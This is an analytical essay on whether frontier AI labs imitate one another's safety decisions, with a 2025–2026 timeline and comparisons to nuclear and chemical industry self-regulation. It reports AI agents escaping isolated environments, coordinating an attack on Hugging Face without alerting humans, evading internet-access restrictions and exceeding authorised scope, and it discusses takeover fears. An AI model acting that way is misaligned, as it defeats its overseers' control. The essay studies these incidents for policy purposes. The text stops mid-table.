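In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released, an arrangement that gives labs different evidence about the same model. Both published their findings in August. Anthropic reported that nearly all the models it examined, from both companies, showed some sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, while OpenAI's own models answered more of them and made more errors.

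An exchange like this provides a check that a common tester can't, because a rival that wrote its tests separately and has a commercial reason to look hard may find a weakness that a lab's own tests don't cover. Each lab also sees the results for itself, so neither has to trust the other's system card.

The 2025 exchange was a limited trial because the models were already on the market, so it could not have changed the decision to release them. Testing an unreleased model would be more useful, but the lab would have to show its next product to a competitor. The two companies' researchers also have much in common, so they may miss the same problems. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes at universities thousands of kilometres apart. Repeating the exchange might reduce its benefit if each lab adopted the other's best tests and neither kept writing new ones.

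Exchanging models would not have uncovered the open connection at Irregular, because the fault was in the test environment. To find it, labs would have had to exchange test records or let a second contractor inspect the first one's work.

### Is it safer for labs to fail together?

People who worry about AI disagree about whether the similarity of the labs is good or bad. Part of the disagreement depends on a simple calculation. The table assumes that four labs each fail 10% of the time, and compares what happens if their failures are unrelated, if they struggle with the same hard cases in the proportions given earlier, or if they always fail together.

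| | At least one lab fails | All four labs fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 34.4% | 0.01% |
| Same hard cases | 17.0% | 4.5% |
| Fully correlated failures | 10% | 10% |

On average, 0.4 labs fail in every row. Correlation leaves the amount of failure unchanged and gathers it into fewer, larger events.

If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, the first column matters most, and similar labs are safer. Four labs building very different systems would create four separate chances of disaster. Risks of this type include an AI system that escapes human control and can't be stopped, and a model that gives a terrorist the missing step in making a biological weapon, since the terrorist needs only one lab to have failed. Researchers who find a way to make one lab's system safer can also probably apply it to the others if the labs are similar.

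The second column matters more where one sound lab can make up for the rest. If one company's model develops a serious fault, hospitals and banks can switch to another company's, unless every model has the same fault. Defenders who use AI to find weaknesses in software are better off if they can find the ones an attacker's model would find, and several different models will usually find more than one model alone. The column also matters more for noticing dangers, because one alert lab may be enough to warn the others.

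For many everyday harms, neither column matters much. If each lab's failure harms a certain number of people, through fraud or bad medical advice, and the numbers add up, the expected total is the same in every row. Correlation raises that total only if a simultaneous failure does more than four times the damage of a single one, for instance by overwhelming the police or hospitals.

A release decision involves both columns, because the labs' models and their reviews can be correlated separately. Suppose all four labs have built models with the same catastrophic flaw, and each lab's review independently misses it 10% of the time. The chance that all four reviews miss it is 0.01%. But if the labs that notice the flaw keep quiet, or the others don't believe them, there is a 34.4% chance that at least one lab releases its model, and one release may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

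Independent reviews therefore protect the public from such a flaw only if a finding at one lab stops the others. With no sharing, the chance of a release is 34.4%, compared with 10% under a single common review that misses the flaw 10% of the time, because the flawed model has four chances to get through. With perfect sharing and trust, the chance falls to 0.01%.

The Irregular incidents came closer to the first of these situations. Once Anthropic had found the fault, it could tell Irregular, which could then warn its other customers and close the connection for all of them. If four labs had had unrelated faults, each fault would have had to be found separately. But the warning was easy to check, required little of the labs and came from their own supplier, none of which would be true of a rival's claim that everyone's next model is too dangerous to release.

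## Release decisions and pauses in 2025 and 2026

Several times in 2025 and 2026, frontier labs made similar safety decisions within months, weeks or hours of one another. To judge whether they were copying, it helps to ask who moved first and how long the others took, whether the later labs had their own evidence, whether they cited the earlier lab, and whether any lab decided differently. The dates below come mostly from the companies' own announcements.

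| Date | Lab | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | OpenAI | Promises to bring some releases forward, a week after a rival's model appears |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological weapons |
| 11 July 2025 | OpenAI | Postpones a downloadable model for more safety checks |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology |
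| 1 August 2025 | Google | Reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think has reached an early-warning level for help with weapons |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.2, reportedly ahead of schedule |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Limits Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Report pauses in some training after their models attacked real systems |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | Begins releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers |
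| 12 September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company |
| Late September 2026 | OpenAI | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models; shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 30 September 2026 | Google | Announces Gemini 4 Argon with restricted access |
| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic | Discloses that it has delayed training its next model |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI | Publish proposals for limits on AI development |

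### Hurrying after a rival's release

The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests and cost far less to use. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive in a post on X and said that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

Altman named the rival himself, so its influence is explicit. But OpenAI could not learn from R1 whether its own unreleased models were safe, so this was an attempt to keep up, not a cascade. It is also unclear which releases he moved. OpenAI released its next model, o3-mini, on 31 January, and had been promising since December to release it around then. The remark is good evidence that a rival can influence OpenAI's timetable, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI cut any testing.

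A second case came in December 2025. Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation*, a critical commentary that relies on press reports, describes an internal memo of 1 December in which Altman declared a "code red" because Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's model on important benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, two to three weeks early according to the commentary. OpenAI could have saved that time on safety testing, but also on engineering or marketing.

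That month, Google released Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3, after delays for safety evaluations, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*. Google had just taken the lead, yet it waited while the company it had overtaken hurried. This fits the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, but their data supported that claim only weakly, and one month at two companies adds little evidence.

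### Safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic was the first lab to apply its stricter protections, in May 2025. OpenAI applied its own eight weeks later, and Google about two weeks after that. Anthropic and OpenAI had both anticipated the need for such protections before May, so the order alone does not show that OpenAI copied Anthropic. On 24 February, Anthropic warned in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet of a substantial probability that its next model would need the stricter protections. The next day, in the system card for its deep research tool, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats.

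These warnings are close to the best evidence an outsider can get, because they record what the second lab thought before the first lab acted. Three months before Anthropic's decision, OpenAI already expected to cross its own threshold, so the most likely explanation is that both companies' models were improving at about the same rate and both companies noticed.

The labs may still have influenced one another in how they handled doubt. Anthropic applied its protections without having established that Claude Opus 4 needed them. OpenAI then did much the same with ChatGPT agent. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, but as a precaution it was treating the model as High. A lab that might otherwise have waited for proof could have found it easier to act without it after a rival had done so. It is equally possible that both labs were following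 their own rules, under which they take precautions when they can't rule out a danger.

xAI broke rank. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it in public. In August it published one, which described filters for biological and chemical weapons. Here a lab moved towards its rivals' practice after they had complained, which is a more direct kind of influence than observation.

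### Restricting models that are good at hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-6 Astra five months later, and Google restricted Gemini 4 Argon before the end of September.

OpenAI had its own reason, since it had rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Less is public about how Google decided.

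Government pressure is another explanation. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #167* (May 2026), the White House wanted to see new models in advance and be able to veto their release, and it had already used that veto to stop Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos. A lab with a similar model would then have had good reason to expect trouble from releasing it to everybody, whatever it thought of Anthropic's example. DiMaggio and Powell would call this coercive pressure.

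According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile account of Anthropic's safety announcements, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. The same account says that an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. If several labs now rely on vetting customers to keep dangerous models away from criminals, they share the risk that vetting fails.

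### Pauses after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and outside investigators then found the attack was worse than it first appeared. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), an NPR report, describes more than 1,000 agents that escaped their isolated environments over several months and found ways to communicate. One agent led the attack on Hugging Face and about 700 followed. At most six considered alerting a human, and none did.

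OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic paused after OpenAI did, but this wasn't herding, because Anthropic had by then found the three incidents involving its own models. Those incidents would have justified a pause even if OpenAI had kept training. Google's models had also entered real companies' systems, but Google does not appear to have announced a similar pause.

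OpenAI stopped again in September, this time halting the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost", it says. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer. In both accounts OpenAI was responding to its own models. Anthropic continued releasing models that week, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out on 22 September.

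The attack also led Altman to admit to something close to a shared blind spot. In a post on 14 September, he said the safety policies that companies had written years earlier, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's, were good for their time but covered the deployment of finished models and not what happens during development, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). OpenAI now writes an explicit safety case, an argument that a system is safe, before any reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

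Altman was overstating somewhat, since both companies' policies already contained some rules for development. But both had expected models in training to become dangerous at a higher level of capability than they did. OpenAI could have inherited that expectation from Anthropic, since it had partly modelled its framework on Anthropic's. It could also have made the same guess independently, when no model could do much harm during training.

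### Nine hours on 12 September

At 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists his rivals' responses in order. Elon Musk, who heads xAI's successor SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right" about an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

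Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was OpenAI's accident, an attack he abbreviated as OAI-HF. He feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He argued that it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, and that every frontier lab should "act as if OAI-HF had happened to them".

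This is a good example of learning from a rival without herding. In the cascade model, a lab sees that its rival has acted but not why. But Amodei had a detailed outside investigation of what the agents did, and could compare it with similar though milder incidents at his own company. His conclusion also differed from the one OpenAI had acted on by then. OpenAI had paused some of its own training but had not publicly asked the whole industry to slow down.

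His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators lasting access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did.

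In his reply, quoted in full in Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026), Altman agreed about pacing and said it had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks. He then called the commitment to independent evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The first part seems to be OpenAI's own view. The company had already paused training in August, and in an interview Fortune recorded the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public that year. The second part is about as clear a case of copying as a public record can provide. Two and a half hours after Amodei published Anthropic's pledge, Altman cited it, praised it and matched it.

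However, OpenAI copied a safeguard rather than a judgement that something was safe. If the evaluators turn out to be useless, OpenAI will have wasted some effort and perhaps gained some false confidence. If it had copied a decision to release, a mistake could have reached the public. The larger risk is that the labs admit the same evaluators and are all exposed to whatever those evaluators miss, as they were with Irregular. Amodei named METR as an example of an evaluator, and METR had already investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI.

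### Why a rival would match a safety pledge

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) offers a theory of how such copying works. He writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the general process a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is also the market leader.

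If he is right, labs sometimes adopt a safety practice because it attracts staff, whether or not they think it makes their models safer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the tactic but worries that it could produce a "social preference cascade". Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may claim to care about a practice when they don't, and a rival could then reasonably overestimate how much it matters to recruits in general.

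Amodei is describing his own company's influence, so his "almost without fail" should be treated with some caution. But the theory fits the events of September fairly well. Many lab employees had already signed the July statement on pacing, which used the phrase "pace the frontier" before Amodei made it his title, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* shows. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A chief executive who turned down a popular safety pledge that week would have had to explain the decision to his staff.

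### Talks that had already begun

The four companies also had political reasons to say the same thing on the same day. Berkowitz notes that the American midterm elections were 51 days away, that legislators were demanding action, and that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. He suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. This shared pressure could have led the companies to make similar statements without copying one another.

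Rubio-Licht (2026), citing CNN, reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, and that these talks began before that week's events. The talks stemmed from an essay Hassabis published in July, which proposed a body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters in Washington that the three labs had been working together on safety for several weeks but gave no details, according to the Greek technology site Infocom.

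Outsiders can't tell how much these talks influenced what happened on 12 September. Nothing public suggests that the companies agreed on the date or on the pledge about evaluators, but the talks make it harder to believe that three rivals independently judged an essay they had just read. Musk is the exception, because neither account places his company in the talks and he had conspicuously stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown by the industry.

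The companies disagreed about how much further they could coordinate without the government. Amodei thought some kinds of coordination would need its support because of antitrust law. Altman replied on 14 September that labs could begin earning trust without an exemption or new legislation, and would need the government mainly for coordination with other countries. However, Infobae cites a report in Wired that OpenAI had recently asked legislators whether a coordinated pause would break the law.

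### Zuckerberg breaks rank

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, rejected calls for an industry slowdown. In a post on 15 September, he wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely, because nobody wants to use an agent that disobeys and a company whose model causes harm faces legal liability. Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking anyone else to wait, according to Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*.

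He rejected a coordinated slowdown but agreed with Amodei on more than the headlines suggested. He described independent evaluators as best practice and said Meta already used them in several areas. He also wanted "a larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators", which would do more to prevent a shared blind spot than having every lab use the same team.

Zuckerberg's argument is weakest where the harm would be too large for a company to pay for, or too rare for its customers to notice in time. He also leaves little room for outside limits. In August he had written that any policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead, according to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*. Meta's own delay lasted several months, which is consistent with that view only if a company can be trusted to choose its own delays. But Punto Informatico notes that a Muse model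 had attacked a real company during a test that summer.

In October, when Meta caught up with the leading labs, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that coordination fails once one party refuses to comply, and that Zuckerberg had refused. But thirteen days later, Anthropic disclosed that it was delaying its next model. Meta's refusal may well have made a general slowdown less likely, but it did not stop every lab from slowing down.

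### Do the pledges protect the companies that made them?

Critics suggested that the labs agreed because they stood to benefit from regulation. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that Saturday night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules written in their favour. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading labs stay ahead by letting them set the standards for everyone else.

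The mechanism is plausible because the same safety costs take up a larger share of a smaller lab's revenue. If embedded evaluators, government tests and waiting periods cost a lab $100 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and 20% for one with sales of $500 million. Tech Trenches makes the same point about the law Amodei proposed in November, arguing that a company that has just sold tens of billions of dollars of shares can easily afford requirements that a lab still trying to reach the frontier cannot. Gomez has an interest too, since Cohere competes with the companies he was criticising.

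Altman answered part of the charge in his posts of 14 September. He said the labs should first do what they could by themselves, and that one of the two ways AI could go badly wrong was for a single lab to have too much power. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had supported the slowdown a day earlier on condition that no "handful of entities" controlled it.

The law Amodei wants would apply only to labs at or near the frontier, which exempts most small companies. It would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. A company seeking protection would be unlikely to request either of those last two provisions. But Tech Trenches reports that a draft bill Anthropic had been showing to Congress in October would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. After criticism,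 an Anthropic policy lead said the company would update that wording.

Sacks's dare is a better test than anyone's stated motives, because a company that only wants to burden its rivals has no reason to burden itself first. By the end of October, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models and Anthropic had postponed its next one. But both kept releasing products, and the pauses could still benefit them by leading to rules that held back smaller rivals. The pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the pledges were only talk, but companies can be sincerely worried and also benefit from the rules they propose.

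If Gomez is right, the labs' agreement is weak evidence that slowing down is safe or wise, because the same commercial interest would have led all the leaders to the same position.

### Two statements on 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei gave more detail about Anthropic's delay. The company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

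Anthropic made other changes at the same time. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable, but it may use it for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier lab to do the same for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are making the same move, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

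OpenAI published its own statement a few hours later. It proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which could loosen as safety techniques improve. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. Altman admitted on X that this was "not a natural position for me" (post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026).

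OpenAI's statement may not have been a reply to Anthropic, although the timing suggests one. It doesn't mention Anthropic, 30 November was also the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT and so an obvious date to choose, and a text proposing a new kind of limit is unlikely to have been written in an afternoon. The clearest influence was OpenAI's on Anthropic. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that labs measure progress by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Amodei welcomed this in his essay as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

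A common measure would make it easier for labs to check one another's claims, but Diario TI reports that the chief scientist conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If every lab tied its safeguards to perplexity alone, a model that had become much more dangerous through better reasoning could fail to trigger them at any lab. OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would reduce that risk if they measured what perplexity misses.

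### Was Anthropic following OpenAI?

OpenAI paused in September. On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its share sale that it had "recently" chosen to delay a new model by more than a month. Amodei attributes the delay to a higher standard of security and alignment. The paragraph announcing it, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), describes the leading American labs as rarely more than a few months apart but doesn't mention OpenAI's pause.

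OpenAI's pause could still have made the decision easier. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on that post, points out that OpenAI had been forced to slow down by about the same amount that autumn. Losing six weeks puts a lab behind an evenly matched rival, unless the rival has just lost six weeks too. In rivalry-based theories of imitation, that is reason enough to slow down when a rival does. The same reasoning could just as easily lead the two labs to speed up together.

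Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm how long the delay was. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished training one generation of models and was calling a natural gap a pause. Tech Trenches raises the same objection, since only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when the work is good enough. But it concedes that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

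The delay may also matter less than it seems. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. He thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. He estimates that the 14-day rule, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians from a speculative model with wide uncertainty.

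Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can set the company back and still do little for everyone else. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. This broke no pledge, because Hassabis had endorsed the direction of Amodei's first essay but had not promised to hold anything back.

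### Delays that no rival prompted

Labs have also delayed models when copying their rivals would have meant releasing them. The best example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. No rival had withdrawn a similar model first, and Google was about to announce Gemini 4.

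OpenAI made even this decision under outside pressure. It came about two weeks after Altman's public promise, while several American states and a senator were investigating the Hugging Face attack. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been especially embarrassing that month. The test results explain why OpenAI doubted GPT-6.1 Astra in particular, and the pressure may help explain why it acted on those doubts.

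An earlier delay came in July 2025, a calmer period, when OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety checks. It gave no new date. Anyone would be able to download and modify the model, and Altman said the company could never take it back after releasing it, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*. Chinese labs were releasing strong open models at the time, so watching its rivals would have given OpenAI a reason to hurry. An OpenAI executive said the team also needed more time to perfect the model, so safety may not have been the only reason for the delay.

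Meta's delay of Muse and Anthropic's long restriction of Mythos probably belong here too. Rivals did not immediately hold back their own models in any of these cases. That is reasonable if the problem was specific to one lab's model, but it also fits the early-warning model's prediction that labs pay less attention to a rival's caution than to its releases.

### Has any lab used a competitor clause?

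No lab appears to have announced that it lowered its safeguards because a rival had weaker ones. OpenAI's clause allowing this requires a public announcement, so the lack of one is evidence that the company hasn't used the clause. The clause also requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker, which would be difficult.

The silence is less informative about other labs. For example, if Meta relied on its comparison with rivals, the public would see only a finding that the model was not critical.

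The closest known case is the open-weight model that OpenAI postponed in July 2025 and released on 5 August. OpenAI's researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and reported that it still performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model below the High threshold. They also compared it with other companies' open models and found that it might slightly increase the biological capabilities available from open models, without substantially advancing them. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

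So rivals' models were part of the case for a release. But OpenAI had first found its model to be below the threshold on its own tests, so it had no required safeguards to lower and did not need the clause.

A lab can usually keep up with a rival without invoking an exception in its safety framework. These frameworks seldom specify how long a model must be tested, so a company can bring a release forward, as Altman promised to do in January 2025, and still comply with every rule it has published. A researcher looking for competitive pressure would probably learn more from testing schedules than from announced exceptions.

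### The limits of a few cases

Timing is weak evidence of copying when companies make announcements this often. Suppose each of four labs announces important safety decisions at random times, averaging one every two months. After any one announcement, there is a 78% chance that at least one of the other three labs will make one within 30 days. The two-month gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's biological safeguards is therefore not evidence of copying. On the same assumption, all three rivals would make announcements within nine hours only about once in four million times, which rules out coincidence for the responses on 12 September. But their timing doesn't distinguish copying from the effects of political pressure or the talks already under way.

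There are also too few cases to estimate how often labs copy. If a researcher studied six unrelated cases and found copying in three, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12% to 88%. Most of the cases from July 2026 onwards are related, because the Hugging Face attack contributed to them.

The publicly known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. People notice when several labs act together, but nobody keeps a list of the times when one lab acted and the others did nothing. Labs also have more reason to announce a pause than a shortened test. The public record therefore probably exaggerates both how often labs converge and how often they converge on caution. Only the labs' internal schedules could correct for this, by showing each model's planned release date before the company saw what its rivals did.

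## What changes where shared norms are weak

Shared norms are standards of good practice that members of a field accept and enforce on one another. A surgeon who skips an accepted check can lose her licence, but AI researchers have no licensing body. Labs disagree about how long to test a model, how much risk is acceptable and who should be able to stop a release. This disagreement could either increase or reduce copying between labs.

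Weak norms may lead to more copying because a lab with no accepted standard for "tested enough" can compare its work with little except what its rivals did. Breed's small-town editors were in this position when they looked to the *New York Times*. But weak norms may also lead to more variety. Shared training and agreed procedures make organisations alike, an effect DiMaggio and Powell described as normative pressure. Without this pressure, each lab may keep its own habits.

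Both predictions can hold at once, because a norm may standardize how labs work while leaving them free to reach their own conclusions. Suppose a norm requires Labs A and B to test for eight weeks and record their verdicts before seeing each other's. If each independently misses a flaw 10% of the time, both miss it 1% of the time. Without the norm, Lab B tests for only two weeks, distrusts the result and copies Lab A's verdict. The labs' methods now differ more, but both miss the flaw 10% of the time.

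A norm can also have the opposite effect. If everyone agrees that a model is safe once it passes a particular test, the norm determines the judgement as well as the method, and a flaw in the test will mislead every lab.

### Two newsrooms with the same figures

*Metrics at Work* (2020), by the sociologist Angèle Christin, compares a news website in New York with one in Paris. Both used Chartbeat, software that shows in real time how many people are reading each article, and both faced commercial pressure to attract more readers.

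In New York, editors watched traffic figures closely and used them to make decisions. Most staff writers paid them little attention, regarding traffic as the editors' business and judging their own work by other standards. In Paris, editors were more ambivalent about the figures and often criticised the pursuit of clicks, but writers followed their own numbers anxiously. Christin found that French journalists saw clicks partly as a commercial measure and partly as a sign that an article mattered to the public.

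The American newsroom separated commercial and editorial work more firmly, which helped its writers ignore the readership figures they could all see. This supports the idea that people rely more on outside signals when norms are weak. But the French journalists had norms too, including a belief that they should take part in public debate, and this belief was part of why the figures influenced them. The newsrooms therefore differed in the content of their norms as well as the strength. Christin also studied only two sites, and the figures measured readers' behaviour, not competitors' judgements.

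Her comparison suggests that, for labs, it matters who is supposed to act on a signal. A lab could let its commercial staff follow rivals' releases while expecting its safety reviewers to ignore them. ABC adopted a similar rule after its mistaken election calls in 2000.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

American nuclear operators built strong norms in a few years. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO worked. The title refers to the operators' belief that a serious accident at any plant could close every plant.

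INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks, including experienced staff from other operators. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with INPO's standards and gives the plant a rating. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but the operators' chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare. INPO also collects incident reports and circulates the lessons, so that one plant's near miss can prompt checks at the others.

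Peer pressure had little effect at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania until the government regulator used its power to close the plant. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the owner's directors blaming senior management, and the chief executive left.

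Nuclear plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the early 1990s than in 1980. The NRC tightened its rules in the same period, so the improvement doesn't show how much INPO achieved by itself.

Peer inspection can also leave everyone with the same blind spot. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant while the corrosion was growing. INPO's norms made operators more alike and probably more careful, but they did not ensure that inspectors looked in the right place.

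### A chemical programme without penalties

The American chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Its trade association launched Responsible Care in 1988 and made participation a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. In the 1990s they assessed their own compliance, and the association did not expel anyone for failing to comply.

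King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using official records of toxic emissions from about 3,600 plants between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each plant's size and industry. Companies with relatively high emissions were more likely to take part. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some estimates suggested they improved more slowly.

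Later research is more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, weighting their emissions by toxicity. It estimated that participation raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, estimated that participation reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%.

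The difference may arise because an explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts publicity, while emissions mostly harm other people and the harm is hard to trace. If AI labs behave similarly, a voluntary programme might do more to prevent agents from escaping, which embarrasses the lab responsible, than to reduce a small chance of a catastrophe that nobody can yet observe.

Nuclear operators faced several sanctions that chemical companies did not. Outsiders inspected their plants, and the chief executives of other operators learned the results. Their mutual insurer considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums, and a regulator could close a plant that ignored INPO's criticism. Chemical companies also had reason to fear sharing the blame for a rival's accident, so that fear was not enough by itself to secure cooperation. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry Self-Regulation and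 Adverse Selection*, compared four trade associations' programmes and found further evidence that sanctions matter. A forestry programme, the only one of the four that expelled companies for breaking its rules, did not attract the more polluting firms the way Responsible Care had.

The nuclear case is an optimistic comparison for AI. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were regulated local monopolies, which gave them two advantages that frontier labs lack. An operator could show its weaknesses to a visiting engineer from another company without losing customers to that company, and it could often recover the cost of safety work through regulated prices.

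None of the chemical studies measured whether members became more alike, so they don't test the two predictions directly. But they show that a written norm may have little effect if breaking it has no consequences.

### Sixteen companies and the same promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House, covering safety testing, protection against theft and public reporting. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how far each company had kept them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and awarded a point only if the company's own public documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed 75.6% of the time and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

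OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3%, and Apple lowest, with 13.3%. The average was slightly over 50%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, had the six highest scores.

| Group | Companies | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
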